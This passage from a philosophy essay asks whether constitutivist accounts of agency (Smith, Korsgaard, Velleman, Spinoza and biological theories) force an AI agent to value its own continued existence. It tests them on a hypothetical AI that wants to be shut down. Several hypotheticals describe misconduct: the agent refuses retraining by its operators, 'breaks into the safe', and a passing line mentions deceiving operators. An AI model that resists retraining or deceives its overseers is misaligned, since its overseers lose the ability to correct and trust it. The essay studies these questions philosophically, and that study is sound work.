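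Smith's premises support the second reading. Lindeman quotes him as saying that the function is to realise an agent's final desires "no matter what their content", and Smith says that an ideal agent's capacity to do this doesn't depend on which desires it has. The comparison with toasters also supports this reading. A toaster that breaks after one slice may be good enough for someone who bought it for a single breakfast, but it isn't a good toaster. Smith also needs a function that all agents share, because he wants to derive reasons that all agents share. If each agent's desires set its function, he would return to the view he attributes to Hume.

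A shutdown-seeker therefore can't escape Smith's argument by saying its own work is nearly done. But the general reading doesn't show that an ideal agent must want to keep existing.

### Stopping and getting worse

Lindeman infers that because the work of agency can't be completed, an ideal agent must keep itself able to do it forever. That doesn't seem to follow. A heat-seeking system that fails early is bad because the missile then misses its target, but an atelic activity can stop without leaving anything undone. If two friends go home at ten when they could have stayed until midnight, their evening together isn't a failure.

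A shutdown-seeker that is turned off for good loses its capacities and any future desires they might have served at the same time. It is like a fire brigade that disbands after everyone has moved away and the buildings have come down. The brigade doesn't fail at anything by disbanding then, though it would leave something undone if the town were still there, since there would be more fires.

Further support comes from a note in which Lindeman concedes that her argument doesn't rule out capacities that cause their own destruction, because ceasing to exist isn't a way of becoming worse. She cites her earlier paper, *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds* (2017), which distinguishes being a bad member of a kind from not being a member at all. In that paper's example, a terrible husband is still a husband until divorce or death ends the marriage. By the same distinction, a divorced man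 isn't a bad husband, because he is no longer a husband.

If ceasing to exist isn't a way of becoming worse, the robustness thesis requires only that an ideal agent not decline while it exists. This fits the 2025 argument, in which Smith asks that agents have and exercise their capacities at each moment they exist. An erased agent has no later moments at which to lack them. The shutdown-seeker can easily meet this requirement because it already has reason to guard against damage that would leave it running but helpless, and so unable to reach its goal.

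Smith's argument therefore seems to support a weaker desire than the one he gives the ideal agent. He says it wants to have and maintain its capacities in the future. But an agent that wanted only *never to exist without them* would protect them just as well while it existed. Shutdown would frustrate the first desire but not the second.

| What happens to the agent | Would it mind if it wanted never to exist without its capacities? | Would it mind if it wanted to go on having them? |
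|---|---|---|
| Damage leaves it running but unable to act | Yes | Yes |
| Someone erases it | No | Yes |
| Someone turns it off for good but keeps the machine | Only if the agent still exists when the machine is off | Yes |

The last case depends on what an agent is. Smith defines agents by their capacities, which suggests that a machine that will never run again is no longer an agent, even if it still physically exists. In 2013 he remarked that someone who wants to lose her capacity to realise her desires is less than ideal, but he may have been thinking of a person who would go on living without it. She would still be an agent, though a less capable one. If so, the remark wouldn't apply to an agent that wants to stop existing.

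Lasting longer does not seem to make an agent more robust in Smith's sense. When Smith explains robustness, he asks whether an agent would keep its capacities if things were slightly different, not how long it lasts. An agent that exists for one day, and would have kept its capacities all day whatever happened, seems as robust as one that does the same for a century. Smith could reply that a toaster that works for twenty years is better than one that works for a week, but a toaster's durability matters because people go on wanting toast. He could also add the premise that a longer life is better, but a shutdown-seeker has no reason to accept it.

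Smith has a motive for insisting on the stronger desire. He extends an ideal agent's concern for its own capacities to everyone else's, and the weaker desire gives poor results when extended this way. An agent that wanted only that nobody exist without these capacities would have no reason to rescue a drowning man, because if he drowned he would no longer exist. But if Smith chose the stronger desire because it leads to a better morality, Bukoski's complaint would be justified. Smith could also explain the rescue with the more modest desire that every agent keep its capacities unless it wants to stop existing. An ideal shutdown-seeker could have that desire too.

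### Weighing the wish to last

But if Smith is right that every ideal agent wants to keep its capacities, the shutdown-seeker's ideal counterpart wants both to keep them and to be shut down. These desires conflict, so we need to know which should take priority.

On Smith's 2013 account, the agent's desire to preserve its capacities outweighs its desire to be shut down, however strong that desire is. Smith called the required desires dominant because an agent has to realise them in order to realise any others. This is true of almost everything people want, since someone who has lost the ability to act can't do much about her other desires. But an agent that wants to be shut down needs its capacities only to bring about its shutdown, and it can't be permanently off and still have them. So this reason for ranking preservation first doesn't apply to it.

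On the later accounts, whether the counterpart wants the agent to shut down depends on how strong its desires are. For example, a counterpart that gives its continued capacities a weight of 6 and being off a weight of 10 will want the agent to shut down, and one with those weights reversed will want it to stay on. As a guide to setting the weights, Smith says the best option is the one whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one chooses is most like the mix in a world where all agents are ideal. This doesn't help much unless we already know whether any agents in that world want to be off. Smith says ideal agents can want very different things beyond the required desires, so he would need a reason to exclude a desire for shutdown. He also accepts that the weights are vague, and suggests that further reflection or social rules could make them more precise.

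Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, discusses a case in which Smith had to weigh two required desires against each other. An ideal agent has an incurable disease that is slowly destroying her ability to think. A drug would slow the disease by making her falsely believe that she is getting better. Taking it would interfere with her knowledge now but protect her capacities later. Smith says she should weigh the two desires by the strengths they must have in an ideal agent. Davis takes this to mean that she should do whatever leaves her with the most knowledge and the most fully realised desires over time, though he isn't sure this is the right standard.

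That test gives a mixed result for a shutdown-seeker. Being turned off would completely realise its only idiosyncratic desire, but it would learn more by staying on. One would have to decide how much extra knowledge is worth to an agent that has no use for it, and Smith's account of the two capacities doesn't settle that.

So even if every ideal agent wants to survive, this means only that it would lose something by shutting down. It could still choose to shut down if its other desires outweighed its desire to survive. A designer who wanted a system that accepts shutdown would have little to fear from a desire that can be outweighed in this way.

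Other agents face a related conflict, because Smith gives them reason both to help the shutdown-seeker keep its capacities and not to interfere while it uses them to get itself turned off. Davis argues for a presumption against interfering, which grows stronger as more of an agent's beliefs, desires and plans fit its choice. One such choice is an unwise career that a person may go on to build a life around. A shutdown-seeker has built all its plans around being off, so the presumption should be very strong in its case. However, Davis also asks what the agent would want if its psychology were fully coherent, and Smith could answer that it would then want to continue existing.

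Perhaps the best reason Smith can give a shutdown-seeker to keep running is that other agents need its help. If an ideal agent wants everyone to have the capacities of an agent, and the shutdown-seeker could do a lot to provide them, its ideal counterpart might want it to delay its shutdown. The shutdown-seeker would then value its continued agency as a means, and only while it was useful to others.

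Even this reason is open to doubt, because Smith derives concern for others largely from an agent's concern for its own future. In Lindeman's version of the argument, an ideal agent protects everyone's capacities because it might one day depend on any of them, but an agent that is about to be erased won't depend on anybody. In 2013, Smith argued instead that an agent's later self is relevantly like another person, so it would be arbitrary to care about one and not the other. But a shutdown-seeker that has no wish to preserve its later self can avoid this arbitrariness by not caring about other people either.

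## Korsgaard and Velleman on unity, reflection and ending oneself

Korsgaard starts from what an agent already accepts when it chooses to do anything, whereas Smith starts from what it would want if it were ideal. Her arguments should therefore bind a shutdown-seeking agent just as it is. She argues that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity, which is Kant's word for the capacity to decide through reason what to pursue, and which a machine could have. She also argues that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent. Either argument might show that an agent must value its continued agency, or only that it must respect its agency for as long as it has it, which a shutdown-seeker could easily accept.

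### From valuing anything to valuing oneself

*The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard's 1992 lectures, starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires. A thirsty woman can ask whether her desire for a drink is a reason to have one. The desire can't settle this, because it is what she is questioning. Korsgaard thinks the woman settles it by consulting her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. She may be a friend, a mother and a psychiatrist, and being a psychiatrist gives her a reason to keep her patients' confidences.

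She could give up any one of these identities, but not all of them, because nothing would then count as a reason for her, and a reflective being can't act without reasons. Korsgaard infers that everyone also has an unchosen identity, as an animal who needs some such conception of herself. If the woman treats her profession as a source of reasons, she must also think it matters that she is the kind of being who needs such an identity, and so she must value her humanity. Korsgaard finds a simpler version in Kant: we take things to be important because they are important to us, and must therefore take ourselves to be important.

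Readers objected that a condition of all value need not be valuable itself. A concert can't take place without air, for example, but valuing the concert doesn't require valuing the air. In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), Korsgaard answers that her argument doesn't need the general principle that conditions of value are themselves valuable. To value a person, she says, is to treat what that person chooses, or what is in that person's interest, as worth pursuing. Someone who pursues an aim simply because it is her own is therefore already valuing herself.

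This is a better argument, but it requires very little of a shutdown-seeker. The agent treats being off as worth working for just because it wants to be off. By Korsgaard's test, it therefore values itself, and it will continue to do so until it is shut down.

A shutdown-seeker finds its actions worth undertaking but doesn't think its life worth prolonging. For most people these go together, and a defender might point out that a practical identity should also make the agent's life seem worth living. But the argument depends only on the actions, since a reflective being without a practical identity lacks a reason to act. Some identities even include their own end. Members of a caretaker government can take their duties seriously while looking forward to being replaced by an elected government, and a shutdown-seeker could think of itself in a similar way.

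Korsgaard doesn't treat staying alive as basic either. In the lectures she says people's strongest obligations come from identities they would rather die than betray, because losing one means being, for practical purposes, dead or worse than dead.

Paul Guyer raises a more general difficulty, which Erkan (2025) sets out in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*. Guyer asks, much as Enoch asks Smith, why anyone should care about being an agent. This question has practical importance for a shutdown-seeker, though not for most people. A shutdown-seeker can accept that it must value its power of choice as long as it makes choices, and still see no reason to keep making them.

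### Kant's argument against suicide

The strongest Kantian case for valuing continued agency is in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where Kant considers a man who kills himself to escape a difficult situation. In a passage quoted in Gentzler's *What is a Death With Dignity?* (2003), Kant says that the man uses his own person merely as a means of keeping his condition tolerable until his life ends. But a person is not a thing, and nobody may use a person, including himself, merely as a means, so the man has no right to dispose of himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* adds the Kantian argument that, because the rational will is the source of duty, it is a practical contradiction for that will to destroy the body it acts through.

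If Kant is right, respecting one's agency includes not ending it. But his argument fits a shutdown-seeker poorly. The man in his example gives up his life to get relief, while the shutdown-seeker wants shutdown for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there seems to be no convincing case of a person who sought death for its own sake, so Kant had little reason to consider one. Gentzler reads the argument more broadly, so that anyone who kills himself treats himself as a mere means to satisfying a desire, whatever that desire is. This would cover a desire to be shut down. But the shutdown-seeker's ending is its goal, not a means to anything. The means it uses are its skills and time, which anyone with a job uses in the same way.

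The charge of contradiction is no more convincing. A parliament can validly vote to abolish itself, even though that vote is its last. Wanting both to be off and to go on making choices would be contradictory, but the shutdown-seeker doesn't want to go on making choices.

Korsgaard explains what went wrong in Kant's argument against suicide by distinguishing valuing humanity as a property from respecting it as a standing. A person who values her intelligence as a property protects it, for instance by avoiding drugs that damage the brain. Citizenship is a standing, because it gives a person the right to vote. Korsgaard thinks Kant's main argument treats humanity as a standing, since it is meant to explain what entitles us to treat our ends as good. But when Kant condemns suicide, he treats humanity as a valuable property that the man throws away. If humanity is a standing, Korsgaard can't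 see why a human being shouldn't be able to "confer value on her own demise", as long as she breaches no other duty. She says she does not wish to defend Kant's prohibition.

Korsgaard does want to keep Kant's other duties to oneself. To do so, she proposes that we value the standing itself, as a role we have to perform well. Developing one's talents is like being a well-informed voter, and avoiding too much alcohol is like not going to the polls drunk. She still says that valuing our humanity includes preserving our rational powers.

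We preserve these powers to be fit for the role, which doesn't require us to value continued agency. A woman who is about to emigrate and give up her citizenship should still turn up sober for her last election, but she doesn't have to stay in the country to vote in the next one. A shutdown-seeker could likewise keep its judgement in good order until it shuts down.

Even a successful argument against suicide might not show that an agent must value going on. Langton (2007) discusses Maria von Herbert, who wrote to Kant in despair after losing the man she loved. Kant's work had given her reasons not to end her life, but apparently none that made it worth living. She told him that she had read about the categorical imperative and "it doesn't help a bit". A Kantian can say that she failed to value something she was committed to valuing, but needs more than the prohibition on suicide to show this,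 because a rule can forbid someone to destroy a thing without requiring her to be glad that it lasts.

### Acting as one agent

Korsgaard's argument from unity may seem more promising, because unity is something an agent has to maintain. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* she says that we think of ourselves as unified for practical reasons, not because of a theory about the self. A person may want to do several incompatible things but can do only one, so she has to settle the conflict. Korsgaard says in the lectures that when the person deliberates, it is as if something over and above her desires were choosing between them, and that she regards the principle she chooses by as an expression of herself.

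A shutdown-seeker does well by this standard. It has only one final goal, so its only conflicts are about means, such as whether to break into the safe now or finish its task first, and it settles them all on the same principle.

Unity also has to last for some time. A woman who decides to write a book makes a law for her later self, who will have to work on it on days when she would rather do something else. In a note to the lectures, Korsgaard adds that the acting self can't coherently exist at just one moment. This rules out an agent that lasts only an instant, but it doesn't set a minimum beyond that. The woman binds her later self until she finishes the book or decides that it isn't worth finishing. A shutdown-seeker that plans to do ten tasks binds its later self for ten tasks, so its life might be short but can still be as unified as a longer one.

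Korsgaard holds that the principle that unifies an agent must also have the form of a law. In the lectures she distinguishes this requirement, which she calls the categorical imperative, from the moral law, which requires principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. "Do whatever will lead to being off" appears to have the form of a law. Kant argued that ending one's life out of self-love couldn't be a universal law, because the natural purpose of self-love is to keep us alive. Korsgaard observes that this argument relies on natural purposes, and it wouldn't apply to a machine without self-love. The moral law might forbid some ways of reaching shutdown, such as deceiving the operators, but that is not an objection to the goal itself.

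Korsgaard could reply that an agent isn't truly unified unless it aims to remain so, but she would then need to explain why agency requires this aim. In *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, Samuel (2022) describes something close to a consensus that no substantive norms follow from an account of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial. Samuel thinks this misses the point of Korsgaard's theory, which is to explain why moral demands bind us at all. Even if Samuel is right, a claim about every agent needs an account of agency that covers every agent. If that account already included a wish to go on, the argument would be circular.

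### Making sense of what one does

Velleman's constitutive aim, self-understanding, is much less demanding. In one of his examples, a person walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly can't remember why he is doing so, and stops to think. His wish to understand himself works in the background, adding to the appeal of actions he could explain by motives he knows he has, but it wasn't his purpose in going out. On this view, a reason for an action is something in light of which the action would make sense to the agent.

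A shutdown-seeking agent could satisfy Velleman's aim of self-understanding unusually well. It can explain that it is correcting a spreadsheet because the operators will open the safe when the spreadsheet is right, and it wants to be off. It can explain its final act in the same way. Most people would find it harder to explain what they did on an ordinary afternoon, because they act from many motives and aren't aware of all of them. If the agent were installing a backup generator that had nothing to do with getting turned off, Velleman's aim would give it a reason to stop.

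A constitutive aim is an aim of each action, and needn't be an aim to perform more actions. So an agent that wants to understand itself needn't want to exist for longer, even though it could then understand more. A chess player aims at checkmate in every game, but she hasn't failed at anything if she wins her last game and gives up chess. Similarly, an agent that has been shut down is no longer doing anything that it could fail to understand.

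The aim Velleman attributes to agents requires them to make sense of what they do, and a goal can make sense of an action even if the agent has no deeper purpose for having that goal. A bare wish to be shut down might still seem unintelligible, because we usually understand a person's wish to die by finding out what she hopes to escape or achieve, and a shutdown-seeker has no such further purpose. But explanations of what people want also end somewhere, often in facts about biology or upbringing. The shutdown-seeker may know exactly how it came to have its wish, because its designers may have told it.

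### A person's value and a person's good

Velleman has also written against some forms of suicide, so one might expect his constitutive aim to count against them. In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (Velleman, 1999), he accepts that we should generally defer to people about what is good for them, but denies that a person may end her life *solely* because of the benefits she would gain or the harms she would avoid.

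Velleman's argument starts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's view that what is good for a person is what it would be rational to want for her sake. A person's good therefore matters only if the person does. Velleman infers that people have a value in themselves, which he, like Kant, calls dignity, and that the value of what is good *for* them depends on it. A dependent value can't outweigh the value it depends on, just as a means can't matter more than its end. So a person who gives up her life for some benefit to herself treats her own value as one more thing to trade. Velleman compares her to someone who offers his own freedom as security for a loan.

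None of these premises is about what actions aim at. The smoker understood what he was doing and could explain it, so he met Velleman's constitutive aim. Velleman objects that the smoker was wrong about his own worth. Also, unlike a constitutive aim, dignity doesn't depend on the agent's point of view. Velleman says that a person's opinion of her own dignity carries no more weight than anyone else's, and that she can't decline to have dignity.

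One step in Velleman's argument does resemble a constitutivist argument. He says that we can't justify a death as good for the person who dies while denying that she has any value, because what is good for her matters only if she matters. Anyone who gives this justification has therefore already accepted that she matters. But a shutdown-seeker wants to be off without claiming that being off would benefit it. The argument applies better to Martin and colleagues' reinforcement learner, which seeks death to escape negative rewards.

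Velleman objects to ending one's life for a certain kind of reason, not to suicide as such. He thinks dignity requires us to respect the people who exist, but not to create more of them. Respecting them need not mean keeping them in existence, and respect can call for destruction, as when librarians destroy tattered books. He therefore allows that suicide may be justified when a person can no longer live with dignity, for instance because unbearable pain has destroyed her ability to pursue anything except relief.

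The argument is open to doubt even in the cases it covers. Relatives of a dying woman sometimes hope, for her sake, that she won't live much longer, and they seem to hope this *because* she matters to them. If so, the fact that a person's good depends on her value doesn't show that she may never end her life for her own good. If Velleman is right, a shutdown-seeker with dignity would have to treat itself with respect while it existed, but it might still have no reason to prolong its existence.

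### Stepping back from the goal

So far the shutdown-seeker has only had to work towards its goal. Korsgaard expects more of a human agent, who can ask whether to act on a desire at all. She says that a lower animal's desires are its will, because it acts on them without making them objects of its attention. A system with one fixed goal might be like this. It could compare many ways of getting shut down, yet be unable to ask whether to seek shutdown.

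In her 2021 paper Korsgaard says that we share agency in general with the other animals and that only rational agency is unique to us. An unreflective shutdown-seeker could therefore be an agent in the way that other animals are. It wouldn't have to value its humanity, because it wouldn't need to endorse its desires before acting on them. Korsgaard's argument would then apply only to reflective agents, so a shutdown-seeker that can reflect is a fairer test of it.

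Suppose that halfway through the agent's work, its operators offer to retrain it so that it would want to keep running and would enjoy its tasks. The agent might refuse because it calculates that retraining would make it less likely to end up shut down. That wouldn't be reflection in Korsgaard's sense, because the agent would be using its goal to assess its goal. Suppose instead that it treats its wish to be shut down as something it could accept or reject. It considers what it would be like to have other wishes and finds nothing confused or shameful about them. But it still prefers to finish its work and stop, and it is willing to make this its principle.

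A reflective shutdown-seeker has done what Korsgaard asks. She borrows Harry Frankfurt's term "wanton" for a creature that has no view about which of its desires should move it. She argues that a reflective person can't be a wanton, because even someone who gives in to every passing desire must be treating passing desires as reasons, and so is acting on a principle. The shutdown-seeker also acts on a principle, and its principle is much steadier.

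One could ask what the endorsement is based on. If the agent endorses shutdown because, say, it thinks no machine should run for long without supervision, it seems to want shutdown for the sake of something else. If it has no such reason, the endorsement may look like the original desire repeated more firmly. But a person can ask herself whether to go on caring about music, decide that she should without finding a further purpose for it, and still listen to music for its own sake.

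A more serious worry is that designers who can train a system to want shutdown can probably also train it to say that it has thought the matter over. People get many of their practical identities from their families and religions, so the origin of an endorsement doesn't disqualify it. The test is whether the agent could have reached a different answer, which would be hard to establish from what it said.

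### Whether reflection would change the goal

Some philosophers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to reconsider a goal like this one. They question Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, but not for general intelligence of the human kind. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a system suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but could never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit is arbitrary, because a system that can consider threats from outside the game should also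 be able to consider better goals.

By the same reasoning, a shutdown-seeker that can work out that somebody might restart it should also be able to consider whether anything matters more than being off. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about what the agent can consider, and the agent in the example has already considered that question.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that a system could be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. A change would usually be a loss by the standard of its current goal, as retraining would be for the shutdown-seeker. Dung adds that people may be similar if we think of their final goals as basic biological drives, since nobody revises the goal of eating or breathing.

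This comparison is doubtful. Hunger strikers still have the drive to eat, but they don't let it decide what they do. They have stepped back from it in just the way Korsgaard describes. Dung also gives a reason that applies only to machines, which is that designers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to be very good at maximising almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the video game as intended. Dung leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence would also be compatible with almost any goal.

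In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. He questions the assumptions about what goals and values are that lead most people to think such a change would be irrational because it works against the present goal. He also notes that engineers call a machine autonomous if it operates without human guidance, whereas philosophers usually mean that an agent chooses its own goal or principle. A shutdown-seeker might have to revise its goal modestly just because it learned more. If it discovered that its operators kept copies of it, it would have to decide whether being off meant that the copies were off too.

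The main disagreement is about what can motivate an agent. Dung's argument depends on the assumption that something can motivate a system only by contributing to goals it already has. Korsgaard thinks that a reflective agent can also be motivated by its judgement about its reasons, to the extent that it is rational. If she is right, a shutdown-seeker could act on the conclusion that it ought to stay on. But it would first need a reason to draw that conclusion, and neither the value of its humanity nor its unity as an agent has provided one. Other people's need for its help might provide one, as on Smith's account, but only while that need lasted.

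A constitutivist would need to show that *every* reflective agent must reject the wish to be shut down. Totschnig says only that a general AI may change its goal, and Müller and Cannon argue only that it could. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that the extinction of humanity would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it, so they don't assume that reflection always favours continued existence. If a shutdown-seeker changed its mind and took up some long project, it would then have a reason to value its continued agency, but that wouldn't show that it had valued it all along.

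## Accounts on which anything that acts must maintain itself

Korsgaard and Velleman leave room for a shutdown-seeking agent because neither holds that acting requires a wish to continue existing. The seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, by contrast, held that everything strives to stay in existence, including every agent, which would make an agent that seeks only its own shutdown impossible. Some theorists of biology and cognition make the narrower claim that a system acts only if it works to keep itself going. If they are right, a system that seeks only its own shutdown may not be an agent at all.

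### Spinoza's argument

The argument takes up four propositions in Part III of Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677).

- Proposition 4: only an external cause can destroy a thing.
- Proposition 5: if one thing can destroy another, the two have contrary natures and can't belong to the same subject.
- Proposition 6: so far as its own power allows, each thing strives to go on existing.
- Proposition 7: this striving is the actual essence of the thing.

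Spinoza treats proposition 4 as self-evident. A definition tells us what a thing is, so he thinks it can't include anything that would take the thing away. Proposition 5 is meant to follow, because a subject that contained two such enemies would contain something able to destroy it. (It might not follow, since the two could destroy each other and leave the whole intact.)

For Spinoza, striving needn't be conscious. He took the word from physics and applied it to bodies as well as minds, and he calls it desire only when the thing striving is conscious of it. Proposition 8 adds that the striving has no time limit, since a thing that by its own nature could exist only until a certain date would contain the cause of its own destruction. An agent therefore could not by nature strive to last only until Friday, any more than it could strive to stop at once.

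In a letter of 1665, Spinoza considers a creature rather like a shutdown-seeker: someone whose nature agrees better with hanging himself than with living (discussed in MacLean-Evans 2023, *External Conditions, Internal Rationality*). He thinks the idea is contradictory, but says that if such a nature were possible, a man who saw that he would do better on the gallows than at his table would be a fool not to hang himself. So Spinoza doesn't think this man would be overlooking a reason to live, and his case depends on showing that nobody could have such a nature.

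### From not destroying oneself to striving to last

Lin (2004), in *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Desire*, agrees with Spinoza's critics that proposition 6 doesn't follow from propositions 4 and 5. Leibniz had noticed the problem by 1699. Even if a thing would never destroy itself when left alone, it might not resist being destroyed by something else. Or it might be very active without any of its actions affecting its survival. Regan's Zeke and Thornley's neutral agent are at least close to this second case, since they pursue their goals without aiming at a longer life.

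Lin finds a better argument in the premises that most commentators skip. Spinoza thinks that finite things are modes of God, or ways in which the one substance exists, and that they express the power by which God exists and acts. On a view of causation common in his time, a cause gives something of itself to its effect. Each thing would then receive some of God's power to exist and use it to go on existing. This may well close the gap, but a constitutivist who used the argument would also have to accept Spinoza's view of God.

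According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001), without that premise proposition 6 is most plausible as a principle of inertia: a thing stays in its present state unless something else changes it. In an early work, Spinoza gave the example of a moving body, which keeps moving until something stops it. But a shutdown-seeker could obey this principle too. If its present state is working towards being off, it will keep doing so until something interferes.

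It is also unclear whether striving amounts to valuing. A stone strives in Spinoza's sense, but we wouldn't say that it values its future. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Spinoza also describes people so obsessed with money or fame that they think of nothing else. He considers this a kind of madness but doesn't deny that they consciously want something other than to survive. So even if everything strives to persist, it doesn't follow that every agent has the attitude constitutivists are looking for.

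### How Spinoza explains suicide

People do kill themselves, and in a note to proposition 20 of Part IV Spinoza describes three ways external causes can make this happen. Someone may twist a man's hand while he is holding a sword and force the sword towards his heart. A tyrant may order a man to open his veins, as Nero ordered Seneca, who obeyed to avoid something worse. Or hidden external causes may affect a person's imagination and body so deeply that he takes on a new nature, contrary to his old one.

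A shutdown-seeking agent doesn't fit any of these descriptions well, because nobody is forcing it to seek shutdown, it isn't avoiding a greater evil, and it may have had no earlier nature for its goal to replace. A Spinozist could answer that its designers are the hidden external cause. But designers also give a paperclip maker its goal. If a goal that comes from outside can't belong to an agent's own nature, then neither machine has a goal of its own, and the shutdown-seeking agent is no stranger than the paperclip maker.

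The case of Seneca has led some readers to think that Spinoza allowed for rational suicide. Steven Nadler argues that we strive to preserve our power of thinking and acting, not the length of our lives. This fits Spinoza's view that a free person wouldn't lie even to save his life. John Grey objects that, for Spinoza, nobody can have an adequate idea of his own non-existence, so Seneca couldn't have compared dying with living. MacLean-Evans replies that Seneca only had to compare what would happen to him up to the moment of death under each option.

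That reply won't help a shutdown-seeker, because the state it values begins only once it has stopped running. But it may not need the reply. A person who makes a will plans for a world without her, and it's hard to see why a machine couldn't form an accurate idea of its own power being off. If Nadler is right, even Spinoza's account doesn't require every agent to want a longer life.

### Candles and time bombs

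Proposition 4 looks false, because a lit candle burns itself out and a time bomb blows itself up. Matson (1977) concludes in *Death and Destruction in Spinoza's Ethics* that the proposition is not universally true and that mistaken physics led Spinoza to it.

Spinozists can answer that a bomb is really at least two things, such as a clock and an explosive charge, because by proposition 5 no single thing can contain its own destroyer. This is fairly convincing about bombs, since we could remove the charge and still have a working clock. It is less convincing about a shutdown-seeker, because its wish to be off explains everything it does. Without that wish, the system would have no reason to do anything, so the wish isn't a separate component as the charge is.

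Don Garrett has developed another answer, that many apparent cases of self-destruction have external causes. Somebody lit the candle, and it needs air to burn. Similarly, the operators open the safe and the button cuts the current, so something outside the shutdown-seeker's program destroys it. But this makes proposition 4 too weak to exclude the agent. A thing can direct itself towards something that will destroy it, like the missile that Bukoski uses against Smith. An agent could spend its whole existence persuading people to turn it off without being the sole cause of its own end. Proposition 6 would rule this out, but the argument was supposed to prove proposition 6.

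Spinozists can also distinguish what is necessarily true of a thing from what belongs to its essence. Lin explains that Spinoza could accept that human beings are necessarily mortal but deny that mortality is part of their essence. Likewise, the Sears Tower is necessarily not the Empire State Building, but that isn't part of what makes it the Sears Tower. Della Rocca argues in *Perseverance, Power, and Eternity* that for Spinoza a coherent essence contains no negation. A candle's burning out would then not be part of its essence, even if it was bound to happen.

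But a shutdown-seeker's goal needn't be part of its essence either. The same machine could perhaps have had a different goal, just as a person who wants to be a nurse could have wanted to be a gardener. A Spinozist who accepts this can keep the principle about essences, but must then accept that a thing can want its own destruction.

### Agents as systems that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) make self-maintenance a condition of being an agent, but not of being a thing. They start from the ordinary idea of a system doing something by itself according to some goal or norm, and derive three conditions from it. The system must mark itself off from its surroundings, be the source of what it does, and act by a norm that comes from its own organisation.

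A gas in a container fails the first condition, because the container holds it together. A kitten warmed by its mother fails the second, because it benefits from the warmth but isn't the source of it. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they fail the third condition because no norm of hers governs them. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It continually rebuilds itself, including its membrane, it controls its own swimming, and sugar is good for it because it would fall apart without food.

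Their full definition begins with a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, helps sustain at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network is an agent in a particular exchange with its surroundings if it adjusts that exchange in ways that help maintain some of its processes. The agent needn't supply all the energy for the exchange. A gliding bird, for example, lets the wind carry it and moves its wings only slightly.

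The case for requiring self-maintenance comes partly from the philosopher Hans Jonas. An artefact is a single thing because people treat it as one. If every agent needed another agent to draw its boundary, there would be an infinite regress, so some agents must draw their own. A similar problem arises for the norms by which an agent succeeds or fails. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to follow the laws of nature, a bacterium can fail to feed itself, and that failure matters to it whether or not anyone is watching.

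On this view a program that seeks shutdown isn't an agent, because people supply its electricity and repair its hardware, and its designers chose its goal. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. The content of the goal makes no difference, so a program designed to make paperclips or to survive at all costs isn't an agent either, for the same reasons.

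Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach the same conclusion about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They find it hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text being processed, the mathematical operations and the hardware, and none of these produces or sustains itself. The model's norms come from the training process, and the model risks nothing by failing. They accept that software that lets a model plan, use tools and keep a memory makes it more of a source of its own behaviour. They call such models automata that can hold a conversation.

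They say one sign that models lack norms is that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it. This is out of date, since models now often find and correct their own errors during long tasks. But the main argument doesn't depend on how well a model performs, because the standards it uses to correct itself still come from training.

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that philosophers who explain the mind as information processing could comfortably count language models as agents. Some biological accounts might count language models too. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) starts from Denis Walsh's view that agents are goal-directed systems with a repertoire of responses, for which circumstances are opportunities or obstacles. For a shutdown-seeker, a locked safe is an obstacle and a task that will open it is an opportunity. Walsh's definition doesn't mention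 self-maintenance, so seeking shutdown wouldn't disqualify a system from being an agent.

A better test of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition would be a machine that maintained itself *and* wanted to be off. They say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so a machine could qualify. Suppose a robot finds its own power and rebuilds its own parts for ten years, because it has to keep working until it has earned its shutdown. It seems to meet the definition during those years. Only its last act would fail to meet it, because that act maintains nothing. The robot's organisation would give it a norm of staying on, even though its final goal was to be off.

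### Bees and salmon

Some animals are a little like this robot. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves its stinger behind and dies. Pacific salmon stop feeding, swim upriver, spawn and die. If an exchange counts as action only when it helps to maintain the animal, the bee acts when it gathers nectar but not when it stings. That is hard to believe, since the bee does both, and the sting is as well directed as the search for nectar.

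One reply is that the self-maintaining system is the colony or the lineage, not the animal. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, since on their account self-maintaining organisation can occur at several levels, from metabolism to social life. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that this kind of account, unlike one based on intentions, can show that some groups are autonomous agents.

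A bee colony fits the definition quite well, because the queen, the brood and the foragers all need one another to survive for long. A salmon lineage fits less well. Each generation makes the next one possible, but the young do nothing to sustain their parents, and the lineage as a whole doesn't obviously regulate anything.

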